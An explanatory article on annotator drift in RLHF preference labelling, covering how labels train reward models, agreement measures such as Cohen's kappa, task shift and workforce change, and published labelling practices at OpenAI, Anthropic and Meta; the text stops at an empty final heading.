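# Annotator drift in preference labelling for language models: why a one-off quality check fails and how to monitor label quality

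## What annotator drift is and how preference labels are checked

Annotator drift is a change over time in how the same person would label the same item. For example, an annotator might compare two chatbot answers in March and prefer the longer one, then see the same pair in June and prefer the shorter one. This is drift regardless of which judgment was better. It causes trouble because anyone who pools the March and June labels is mixing two standards, usually without knowing it.

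Annotator drift matters for language models because developers train them partly on human judgments about which answer is better. Annotators (people a developer or its contractor pays to label or compare model outputs) often have to pass a test when they join a project. Their work may then go on for months, and the project's managers treat the test score as evidence of its quality throughout.

### From a judgment to a trained model

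The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer starts with a language model that can already write passable answers, collects prompts, and has the model answer each one at least twice. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random, which is called sampling. An annotator reads two of the answers and chooses one, and the record of that choice is a preference label. Some projects also record the strength of the preference. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a study of models that summarise Reddit posts and news articles, annotators used a nine-point scale to mark how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

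Next the developer trains a reward model on the labels. This second model, often a copy of the language model with a new output layer, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The language model writes answers to many more prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Annotators never see most of these answers, so a habit they share can affect far more text than they read. In the summarisation study, the first reward model learned from about 10,800 labels (later ones had more), while the reinforcement-learning runs lasted a million episodes, each with one summary and one score.

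Labels and scores meet in a formula that *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) traces to a paper by Bradley and Terry from 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the formula gives the probability that an annotator prefers A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half. With $r_A = 2$ and $r_B = 1$, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73.

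Training uses the formula in reverse, starting from the labels and searching for scores that make the annotators' choices probable. In the version given in *HPS* (2025), the penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if an annotator chooses A and 1.31 if an annotator chooses B, and a choice of B pulls the two scores closer together. Over many similar pairs, the gap between the scores settles where the formula's probability matches the share of annotators who chose A. A share of 73% corresponds to a gap of 1. If the share falls to 60%, the gap falls to about 0.41, even though no annotator has made a mistake.

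Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which doesn't need a separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives this method by replacing the reward in the same formula with the logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become under the language model since training started. The quality of the preference labels matters just as much, because the method still trains on them.

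### What a quality check measures

Quality control typically starts with written guidelines. A few people the developer trusts label a batch of items, discuss their disagreements, and agree on answers to create a calibration set. Each new annotator then labels the same items in a test called the onboarding check. Those who reach the pass mark move on to paid production work, where their labels enter the training data.

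Even testing annotators before they start is better than the norm, if a short course for survey researchers is a fair guide. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) describes a common practice in which annotators get a PDF of instructions and start production immediately, with quality checked only after the data are in. It lists as better practice a "Gold Set" that annotators must pass before starting, along with real-time monitoring of agreement.

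The score on a calibration set is usually accuracy, the share of an annotator's labels that match the agreed answers. Whether a picture shows a cat has a clear answer, but Eckman and colleagues class judging which response is "better" as a subjective task, so its answer key is itself a set of opinions. In the summarisation study, annotators matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time on one subset of comparisons, while the researchers matched each other 73% of the time (the margins of error overlap). When the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. A score of 77% may therefore be poor if the key came out of long discussion, but about as good as anyone could manage if the key is one researcher's private choices.

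Where no key exists, a project can compare annotators with each other. The simplest figure is the percentage of items on which two of them give the same label, but some of that agreement would occur if both were guessing. When agreement is the main interest, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, point to Cohen's kappa, a coefficient that corrects for chance:

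$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance alone. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

Two annotators might compare 100 pairs of answers, each picking the left-hand answer 50 times, and agree on 75 pairs. Chance would give 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.5. Suppose the same annotators then judge 100 single answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Each finds 90 acceptable, and they agree on 84. Chance would give 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. They agree more often on the second task, but the evidence that they are applying a common standard is much weaker.

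Neither figure rules out a fault that the annotators share. For example, two annotators who always choose the longer answer agree perfectly. Kazdin (1977), in *Artifact, bias, and complexity of assessment*, made the general point about human observers that we can trust an agreement figure, however we calculate it, only after removing the biases that can inflate it.

A project can also test whether annotators agree with themselves by having them label earlier items again without telling them. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, did this with two annotators and 80 hidden repeats each. One kept the original label on 61 repeats (76%) and the other on 67 (84%). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports worse consistency in PRISM, a preference dataset of human ratings of chatbot answers. The median annotator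 gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated. Similar prompts are not identical, so some of these gaps may be sensible responses to different content.

Drift differs from inconsistency because it has a direction, at least for a while. An annotator who wavers on close calls will flip some labels each way, so the average stays the same. The antithesis study shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart in a small sample. The annotator with the better record on repeats labelled 5.6% of items from 2026 papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, on a different day. But among the 80 repeats, only two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed from it, which is too few to settle whether the annotator's standard had moved.

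### How production comes apart from the check

An onboarding score measures how particular people judged particular items at one time, under one version of the guidelines. The people, the items and the guidelines can all change after the test.

Task shift occurs when the mix of items in production differs from the mix in the calibration set, while the annotators stay the same. For example, the calibration set might contain short factual questions where one answer in each pair has a plain mistake. Two months later, the queue might consist of pairs of long programming answers that are both correct but differ in clarity. An annotator who was as careful as before would get worse results. In the summarisation study, the researchers agreed with each other on about 80% of the easiest comparisons (a model's summary against a human-written one) and about 65% of the hardest (two summaries from the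 same model after reinforcement learning). Moving from the easiest pairs to the hardest would therefore lower agreement by about 15 percentage points, even if nobody judged differently.

RLHF tends to cause this shift by itself, because the model whose answers people compare keeps changing. The summarisation researchers drew each batch from whichever models seemed best at the time, without a systematic plan. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes "online" RLHF, where developers keep collecting preference labels adaptively during training. A calibration set from the first week then contains answers from an outdated version of the model.

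Annotator drift, in the strict sense, is a change in the annotator rather than in the items being labelled. For example, after some thousands of comparisons, an annotator may tire of answers that open with a compliment to the user and begin to reject them even when they are more accurate. Such changes may build up over months, but they can also happen within an hour. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows individual annotators through CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which each person sorted 200 small pictures in a row, with 10 attention checks. One annotator's accuracy was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then fell sharply. Another improved at the start, stayed near perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered, but still passed the attention checks. The researchers chose these cases for the shape of their accuracy curves, so the cases show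 that such changes occur but not how often. Sorting pictures also differs from comparing two answers. For preference labels, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions change an annotator's state and that the resulting distortion carries through into the reward model.

Workforce change means that different people or tools do the labelling. A contractor might hire forty new annotators from a country where blunt answers sound rude. An annotator who passed the test might hand the account to a relative, or paste each pair into a chatbot and copy its answer. Each of these labellers may be consistent, in which case hidden repeats would not reveal that the dataset's labelling standard has changed.

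When developers rewrite the guidelines, they change the labelling standard on purpose. Suppose annotators were first told to prefer the most complete answer and are now told to penalise unnecessary length. An annotator who follows the new guidelines will reverse many earlier labels, and the more closely they follow them, the worse they will score on the old calibration set. The problem would be the set's answer key, which needs to be rewritten along with the guidelines. The old labels are harder to deal with, because they were made under a standard the developer no longer uses.

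Asking the original annotator to relabel a pair from the first week helps to separate these cases. Under task shift alone, the label should stay the same, apart from the annotator's usual inconsistency. It tends to change under drift, and it should change under new guidelines wherever the new rule applies. If the original annotator still gives the old label but recent labels on similar pairs look different, someone else may be doing the labelling.

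### A loose term with an older history

People who write about machine learning rarely distinguish these cases. In *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems*, Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) interviewed 42 practitioners and used "annotation drift" for any drift in the annotation process. The term covers people who change, team members who are replaced, and a procedure that is rewritten. Their account rests on three of the interviewees, one of whom had lost a good deal of data because no one had worked out how to convert labels from the old standard to the new. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) links "manual labeling drift" to both the properties of the task and the annotator's state of mind.

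The summarisation study used "labeler drift" to mean a gradual shift in the criteria labellers apply, which it attributed to new people joining and existing people doing more of the task. To check for drift, the researchers included comparisons between their baseline model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches, and tracked how often labellers preferred each. The rate stayed roughly constant, within noise. This is decent evidence that the workforce as a whole did not shift much on that kind of comparison, though individual labellers could have shifted in opposite directions without changing the overall rate.

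In educational testing the established term is "rater drift", and it usually refers to changes in severity, meaning how harshly someone marks compared with others. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, used it for variation in the severity of a group of essay markers across five successive periods. They found that the markers moved towards the mean. Drift of that sort can raise agreement between markers, so agreement alone is a poor way to detect it. Donoghue and Sgammato define rater drift as changes in scoring across occasions, which can be detected by having old essays marked again. Their definition requires the same essays but not necessarily the same markers, and they note that the same issues arise when a scoring program replaces people.

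Psychologists often measure behaviour by having people watch it and write down codes. They call a change over time in how these observers code "observer drift", and class it as a problem of instrumentation. *Revisiting an Analysis of Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple Baseline Designs* discusses the danger that a treatment appears to work only because the observers have changed how they code. Testing observers at the start gives limited protection. In *Good role models*, a video study of how parents brush their teeth, all the examiners reached a reliability of at least 0.9 (where 1 is perfect) before they started, but a second, blinded coding of ten random videos later exposed drift in one examiner. Drift does not always happen. *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* found minimal variation over nine months of coding.

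In an early experiment on observer drift, *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, Taplin and Reid (1973) trained 18 students to code filmed family interactions until they reached 70% agreement with a standard on two consecutive days. When the students began what they believed was real data collection, their reliability fell by an average of 16%. It fell abruptly and then stayed fairly level, whereas slowly sliding standards would be expected to produce a gradual decline. Taplin and Reid suspected that observers may qualify on relatively simple material, and they found that reliability was lower on film segments with more complex behaviour. Some of what they called drift may therefore have come from a change in the task rather than in the observers' standards, and the term is still ambiguous in this way.

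## How labelling projects move away from their onboarding checks

Taplin and Reid suspected that their students had qualified on easier film than they later had to code. Developers of language models have described some versions of the same problem in their papers. In one of the earliest, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers trained models to continue stories and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Freelancers labelled preferences by choosing the best of four texts, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, ran the quality control.

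Scale began by teaching the task to a few labellers it trusted. They labelled a large set of texts, and the items on which several of them agreed became a benchmark. Scale then mixed these items into the freelancers' ordinary work, kept a running estimate of how well each person did on them, and dropped people who did badly. Checks therefore continued well after the first day, but all the benchmark texts came from the model as it was before any training on human preferences. At first they looked just like the ordinary tasks, but they became distinguishable as training changed the model's writing. A freelancer could then have taken care over the benchmark and rushed the rest. Even for a conscientious freelancer, the estimate increasingly reflected performance on a kind of text the model no longer wrote.

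The project also collected labels "online", feeding each one into training almost immediately. The researchers found it hard to keep label quality up over a long period this way. They often noticed a drop only after a training run had finished, sometimes well after. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have learned from that worker's labels.

Afterwards, two of the researchers relabelled a sample of queries that five freelancers had each answered. On the Reddit summaries, the two researchers chose the same text 61% of the time, but a researcher and a freelancer did so only 38% of the time. Guessing would give 25% agreement. The sample included only texts from the original model, so these figures can't show whether the labelling got worse as the texts changed.

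After 60,000 labels, the trained summariser copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, yet labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers also suspected that some labellers mainly checked whether a summary was copied, because that was quick, and that quality control had missed this. Under either explanation, the labellers may have applied the same unwanted standard throughout the project.

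An earlier version of the task seems to have produced annotator drift in the strict sense. Labellers rated each text from 1 to 10, and their ratings tended to shift during training as they adjusted to the changing model's output. A text rated 7 among clumsy ones might be rated 5 among polished ones. The researchers mention this in one sentence without measurements, so it is an informed observation rather than a finding.

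### Closer supervision, and what it still missed

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* tried to fix the mismatch a year later. It replaced online collection with large batches, which left more time for quality control. New labellers were paid to train on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who met minimum levels of speed and agreement with the researchers stayed on.

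Checks continued after that. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a pool shared with other labellers. The researchers occasionally did the task themselves to measure agreement, gave feedback on disagreements, held office hours, and dismissed the weakest workers. OpenAI's next summarisation project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), adopted some of these techniques and often had a second labeller comment in detail on a finished task, and the first could reply.

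The best-known result of this effort, the 77% agreement between labellers and researchers, covers only pairs of summaries from one supervised model (a model trained to imitate human-written summaries). The researchers used those pairs because they had labelled more of them than any other kind. They estimated 73% agreement for the whole training set. Agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. A labeller's figure therefore depended a good deal on which pairs they received.

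The pairs that labellers compared changed substantially. All 10,790 labels for the first reward model were for summaries written by people or by a single supervised model. The researchers added about 17,600 labels for the final reward model. About half of these (8,665) were for pairs of summaries from the same model after reinforcement learning, the kind of pair on which agreement was lowest. The researchers' regular check for drift used one of the easiest kinds of comparison, so its results could have stayed flat even if labellers were struggling with the new pairs.

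*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, covered many kinds of request, not only summaries, and some were on sensitive subjects. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge the answers, so the entry test was broad too. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and stated which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers looked for 75% agreement with their own labels on the flagging and ranking, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. These were soft cutoffs, and the researchers made the final selection by judgement.

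The researchers chose many of the later changes themselves. They revised the instructions as they worked out what they wanted to measure, and changed the extra questions that labellers answered about each output. They dropped one that asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", because it called for too much speculation about how people would use the text. They also told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but reversed that priority for the final evaluations. Given a useful answer with a false claim and an accurate but less useful one, a contractor who followed both sets of instructions could prefer the first in training and the second in evaluation.

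The study's results make it hard to credit the screening with making the labels consistent. The researchers hired a second group from the same vendors without testing them, and these unscreened labellers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. This doesn't make the unscreened group better, since people can agree on a poor choice, and a test for sensitivity to different groups' concerns might even select people with more varied opinions.

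In a separate experiment, the researchers split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the labels of four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. Accuracy was therefore slightly lower for new labellers from the same pool, and the gap might well be larger for a workforce recruited elsewhere.

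Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its researchers largely let crowdworkers follow their own intuitions about which answer was more helpful or harmless, and did not filter them on agreement. They assessed the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who produced about 80% of the data, on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. The theory was that people who write well and hold interesting discussions also judge answers well.

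The researchers compared their own labels with the crowdworkers' only afterwards. They found about 63% agreement, which they called poor, and noted it as a possible complication in evaluating their "online training" programme of repeated collection on newer models. A single average calculated in retrospect can't show whether agreement changed during collection. When a few people do most of the labelling, one person's departure or change of habits could also noticeably affect the dataset. If 20 people produce 80% of the labels, for example, each contributes about 4% of the dataset on average.

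Cohen's kappa makes the three projects' figures easier to compare, because the 2019 freelancers chose among four texts while the later labellers chose between two. The values below assume that random guesses would be spread evenly across the options.

| Study | Agreement between researchers and labellers | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Reddit summaries | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
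| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, whole training set | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |

The improvement from 2019 to 2020 fits the idea that closer supervision works, but the 2020 researchers also left out comparisons where either side was indifferent, which tends to raise agreement. Open-ended conversations are also harder to judge than short summaries, so the lower figure for Anthropic's project may be due as much to the task as to the lack of filtering.

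### Why each training round changes the task

When RLHF improves the model's answers, annotators in the next round judge better answers than before, and two good answers are often harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

The formula that links labels to scores shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the scores of the two answers in an early pair differ by 2. An annotator then prefers the higher-scoring answer with probability 0.88, and two annotators who choose independently agree 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²). After some rounds of training, the scores in a typical pair might differ by only 0.5. The probability then falls to 0.62, and the two annotators agree only 53% of the time. They are applying the same standard as before, but a manager who saw only the fall in agreement could easily conclude that they had become careless.

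This happened on a large scale when Meta collected labels for *Llama 2* (2023). The company gathered over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, taking the answers from better versions of its chat model as they became available. Annotators marked how much better the chosen answer was. Over the batches, the share of pairs they marked as "negligibly better" or unsure rose sharply, while the share with a strong preference fell. The researchers attributed this to the improving model, which left annotators to choose between two equally good responses.

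Their explanation is plausible, but other things changed at the same time. Meta added annotators as the project went on, and the existing ones became faster and more familiar with the task. The researchers also deliberately collected more multi-turn conversations, which made the items longer. Annotators who had grown more cautious about claiming a strong preference, or who read long conversations less closely, would have produced the same pattern.

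The answers that annotators compare can change on a fixed schedule. For the image-related part of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta made weekly updates to the pool of models that supplied the answers. Annotators rated each pair on a seven-point scale and could also correct mistakes in the answer they had chosen. Meta made these corrections optional because it saw a trade-off between volume and quality.

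*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes repeated improvements to chat models already in use, provides evidence that successive batches differ. The developers tested each reward model on batches collected after the newest one in its training data. On what the paper calls static conversation data, the reward models predicted annotators' choices in these later batches with about 55–60% accuracy. On interactive conversations, accuracy was 50–55%, little better than chance. Accuracy on a batch rose once the developers added it to the training data. The model that included the batch of 29 December 2024 reached 74% on that batch's static data and 67% on its interactive data.

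The reward models' accuracy on older batches stayed stable or improved slightly as new data came in. This suggests that the new batches contained new kinds of answers or conversations, more than that annotators reversed their earlier preferences, although annotators could have changed their criteria only for features that were rare in the older batches. But if a reward model trained on all the earlier labels predicts the next batch so poorly, an onboarding score is unlikely to be a much better predictor of how well annotators will label that batch.

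### A recent project in detail

Large developers seldom publish the numbers and thresholds used in their quality checks. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It describes how Meta built Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A labelling company recruited the annotators for two waves of work in 2025, from 10 April to 5 May and from 19 September to 7 October.

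At each turn of a conversation, annotators chose their favourite of four responses. Their instructions were to give their personal opinion and ignore what the company or anyone else might value. Personal opinions have no answer key, so the quality checks had to measure attention and effort rather than accuracy.

Every annotator first completed ten training tasks with the same structure as the production tasks. In this phase, 9.4% of the tasks were attention tests, where only one response was relevant to the prompt. For example, the prompt might ask for an essay for a school science project, and the other responses would be a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise. The project removed anyone who failed two or more of these tests.

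It also grouped annotators into queues of 500 from one country and language, and no queue could start production until it had passed at least 85% of its attention tests. During training, annotators explained each choice in writing, and reviewers graded the explanations from a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations as high, medium or low quality. At least 85% of the explanations had to be graded medium or high before a queue could move on.

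These thresholds are less strict for individuals than they look. If the 9.4% counts whole tasks, ten tasks contain just under one attention test on average, so few annotators could have failed two unless the project gave some people more tests than others. The 85% rule applied to the queue, so a careless annotator in an attentive group could pass with everyone else. Picking the science essay over the cruise shows that someone has read the responses, but not how they will choose between two sensible essays.

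Zhang and colleagues describe attention tests only for the training phase. In production, the project asked for written explanations of 28% of annotations and audited them in a similar way. It removed people who wrote low-quality explanations for two or more annotations, copied and pasted their explanations, or seemed to use AI tools to write them. In total, it removed more than 350 annotators for failing multiple checks, roughly one for every ten who took part. This total isn't broken down by phase, so it doesn't show how many people passed the training and then did poor work.

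The work also changed after the entry test. In production, annotators started with prompts the project supplied, then wrote their own about something that mattered to them, such as religion, family or politics. The second wave targeted groups that the first had under-represented, so a difference between the April and October labels might reflect the change in annotators rather than a change in opinions. Each wave lasted less than four weeks and the median annotator completed 26 conversations (one completed 249), so annotators had less opportunity to form habits than they would in months of full-time labelling.

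Language also complicated the audit. Annotators had to write their explanations in English so that the labelling company could check them, although 66% of the comparisons were in other languages. Some explanations graded as poor may have come from people who judged the responses carefully in Hindi or Portuguese but struggled to explain themselves in English, so a poor grade does not necessarily indicate a lack of effort.

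### Training, time and turnover

Developers write about the labelling procedures they designed. Information about the conditions in which people carry out those procedures comes mainly from workers, unions and journalists, who rarely have access to the labels.

Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports on a survey of 160 people in the United States who do data work for AI systems, along with 15 interviews. Of those surveyed, 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks for which they had not been adequately trained. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to complete the task accurately. The median wage was $15 an hour.

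A workers' organisation ran the survey with TechEquity, an advocacy group, and both want better conditions for these workers. The sample is small and covers various kinds of data work (one interviewee rates search results for Google). The 87% therefore suggests that the problem is common, but it isn't a reliable estimate for people who label preferences. An onboarding check can miss this problem because someone can pass a test on general questions and then receive tasks in medicine or law.

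Bianet, a Turkish news site, gives a much more specific account. It interviewed a communications freelancer, whom it calls Victoria, who had worked on a project for a leading AI laboratory through a recruitment platform. Such platforms find professionals to write prompts and grade model outputs. According to the article, applicants get in through a video interview with an AI avatar, which assesses the content of their answers, their pace and their use of filler words. Mercor, one of these platforms, claims to accept only 1–2% of applicants. Selecting so few people may well raise the general standard, but an interview about someone's expertise does not test whether they would label a pair of answers as the client wants.

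Victoria says that soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and stopped paying for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce tripled, and workers competed for tasks that disappeared within seconds. The grading criteria kept shifting, and team leaders rarely answered requests for clarification. Her work fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks, and she left after a little over two months.

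If this one worker's account is accurate, the time allowed, the people and the criteria all changed within about ten weeks of her being hired. Victoria asked for anonymity because of confidentiality clauses, and the article names neither the platform she worked for nor the laboratory, so neither company has had to confirm or dispute what she says. There is also no comparison of labels from before and after the time was cut. With less time, annotators might check fewer facts and choose whichever answer looks better at first glance. The cut might also just remove idle time, as the client presumably hoped.

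bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included misclassifying workers as contractors, unpaid waiting time and invasive screen monitoring. Surge AI, another labelling company, faces class-action claims of wage theft and misclassification. These cases show that working conditions are contested, but they provide little evidence about label quality because nobody involved had to establish whether the labels were good.

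Workers elsewhere describe a change in the tasks themselves. In The Conversation, a researcher reports on interviews with ten data workers in China and Australia, part of ongoing fieldwork. All ten said that as AI improved, they got less work and the remaining tasks were harder and took longer. Most did general tasks such as drawing boxes around objects in images, so this isn't direct evidence about preference labels. But preference labelling could change for the same reason. When developers let models handle the easy judgments, people get a higher share of the difficult ones, and a calibration set from before the change would be too easy.

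The same interviews suggest the workforce turns over quickly. Companies want to keep experienced workers, who need less instruction and work faster, but many leave because the pay is poor. Some companies have responded by recruiting people with fewer alternatives, for example through local government schemes for disabled people. Workers often don't know whether people or AI systems assess their work, and they have little right to appeal. An annotator who is marked down without an explanation can't easily tell which standard to return to.

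### When someone or something else does the labelling

All of these changes can happen while the person who passed the test is still doing the work. Projects can't take even that for granted, because annotators can share accounts or let a chatbot choose the preferred response.

The main direct evidence in these projects concerns AI tools, and it is thin. Community Alignment's reviewers suspected some annotators of using AI to write their responses, but Zhang and colleagues don't count these cases separately. Some of the suspicions may be wrong, since a careful person writing in a second language can sound like a chatbot. Reviewers may also have missed cases. Only 28% of production annotations came with written explanations. For the rest, reviewers would have had no prose to examine, and a model's choice looks the same as a person's.

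Attention tests are unlikely to catch annotators who hand their work to a language model. A model can easily tell a science essay from a cruise booking, so these annotators may do better on such tests than a tired person who does the work unaided. Agreement figures can also mislead, because annotators who consult the same model will tend to agree with each other. The project may mistake this for good calibration, when the dataset would contain that model's preferences rather than the annotators' own.

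Shared accounts are even harder to document, because both sides have reason to keep quiet. According to the interviews in The Conversation, workers in China can't use American platforms, which generally offer better-paid tasks, and risk a ban if they get round the block with a VPN (software that hides a user's location). An account held by someone in an eligible country would be valuable to such a worker. That explains why a market in accounts might exist, but not how large it is or how its users label. Even if the borrower were a better annotator than the account's owner, the project would have an onboarding score for one person and labels from another.

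## What an onboarding score can and cannot predict

A project with a pass mark uses an annotator's score on one set of items to predict their performance on another. *PLLuM* (2025), for example, describes a family of Polish language models whose preference annotators first went through a calibration phase. Only those whose agreement with expert labels met the project's thresholds moved on to live work, and the project kept checking quality afterwards. Relying on the entry score alone assumes that differences between the items, changes in the annotator's accuracy and luck in the test all have little effect. Simple algebra shows how much each can matter.

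### Splitting the loss of accuracy

The argument assumes that every item has a right answer, in production as well as in the calibration set. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes an "extension" model of labelling, in which annotators stand in for the developers' judgment, and gives InstructGPT as an example. Under this model, the right answer is the one the developers would have chosen, even if they never see the pair. For projects that want annotators' personal opinions, as Community Alignment did, the argument applies only to measures such as attention tests.

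It also assumes that accuracy depends on the type of item, written $x$ below. Let $w_c(x)$ be the share of the calibration set that belongs to type $x$, and $a_0(x)$ the annotator's accuracy on that type at onboarding. Leaving luck aside for now, the onboarding score is

$$S = \sum_x w_c(x)\,a_0(x)$$

By some later period $t$, production has its own mix of items, $w_t(x)$, and the annotator has accuracy $a_t(x)$ on each type. Accuracy in production is

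$$A_t = \sum_x w_t(x)\,a_t(x)$$

To separate the causes of the change, take the accuracy that the annotator would have had on the production mix without changing at all, $\sum_x w_t(x)\,a_0(x)$. Adding and subtracting this quantity gives

$$A_t - S = \sum_x \big(w_t(x) - w_c(x)\big)\,a_0(x) \; + \; \sum_x w_t(x)\,\big(a_t(x) - a_0(x)\big)$$

The sum with the difference in shares is the effect of task shift. The second sum, with the difference in accuracies, is the effect of annotator drift if the same person is working under the same guidelines. If someone else has taken over the account, this second sum also includes the difference between the two people.

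Suppose there are only two types of item, easy and hard:

| | Share of calibration set | Share of production | Accuracy at onboarding | Accuracy later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 30% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Hard | 20% | 70% | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The onboarding score is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.65, or 0.89. On the production mix, with the same accuracies, the annotator would score 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.65, or 0.74. With the later accuracies, the score is 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.7 × 0.60, or 0.696. The score has fallen by 19.4 percentage points, 15 from task shift and 4.4 from drift. Restoring the annotator's original accuracies would recover less than a quarter of the loss, but a manager who saw only the two totals might still send the annotator for retraining.

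The exact split depends on which mix of items is used to measure drift. The formula uses the production mix. On the calibration mix, drift accounts for 3.4 points and task shift for 16, because the annotator slipped more on hard items and the calibration set has fewer of them. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) developed a similar split for machine-learning models in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. In one of their examples, a model trained on West Virginia census data predicted employment with 70% accuracy there and 61% in Maryland.

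They measure the change in judgment on a compromise mix that gives most weight to types common in both places, and concede that the division of the remaining loss can be somewhat arbitrary. In the example above, this mix gives a drift of 3.8 points. Task shift is the main problem in all three versions, so the choice among them makes little practical difference here. It would matter more if the two causes were of similar size.

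How the project defines its types can matter more. Suppose that "hard" covers programming questions, which the annotator gets right 55% of the time, and factual questions, which they get right 75% of the time. With equal numbers of each, accuracy on hard items is 0.65. If programming questions grow to three quarters of the hard items, accuracy falls to 0.60, the same fall as in the table, even though the annotator has not drifted. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) describes a similar difficulty in ecology, where a rise in one broad class of plankton may come from a single species that the researchers did not count separately.

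Task shift can also cause drift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) cites cognitive science research showing that people classify an item differently depending on the items around it. The shifting 1-to-10 ratings in OpenAI's 2019 project may have been an example. The formula counts this as drift, although the remedy might be to change the queue rather than the annotator.

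### When the higher scorer does worse

A project could tolerate onboarding scores that are too high for everyone, as long as the people who do best on the test also do best in production. But if annotators have different strengths, the order can reverse. Suppose annotator A is right on 98% of easy items and 60% of hard ones, while B is right on 92% and 75%. A scores higher on a test where 10% of the items are hard, but B is more accurate in production if half the items there are hard.

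| | Calibration set (80% easy) | Production (30% easy) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.904 | 0.714 |
| B | 0.886 | 0.801 |

A pass mark of 0.90 would admit A and reject B, even though B would have done almost nine points better on the actual work. B outperforms A when hard items make up more than about 29% of the mix.

Reversals like this may be uncommon when items differ only in difficulty. Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *How Many Workers to Ask?*, analysed 250,000 answers by 3,000 workers on an internal Microsoft platform. They sorted workers into nine groups by average error rate and questions into nine groups by difficulty. The better groups did at least as well as the worse ones at every level of difficulty.

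This is only moderate evidence against reversals. The researchers formed the groups from the same answers they then compared, and each group's average can hide individuals who did relatively well on hard questions. They also counted the majority's answer as correct, so a worker who saw something most people missed would have looked worse. The study doesn't compare different skills, such as checking code and judging the tone of a condolence letter, where people's strengths might differ more.

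In the same data, the groups' error rates differed far more on hard questions than on easy ones. On the easiest questions, the worst group's error rate was 4 points above the best group's, and the middle group's was 1 point above. On the hardest, those gaps were 50 and 29 points. A calibration set made up mostly of easy items would therefore barely separate people who perform very differently on difficult pairs, even if their order never changed.

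### The same problem in machine learning

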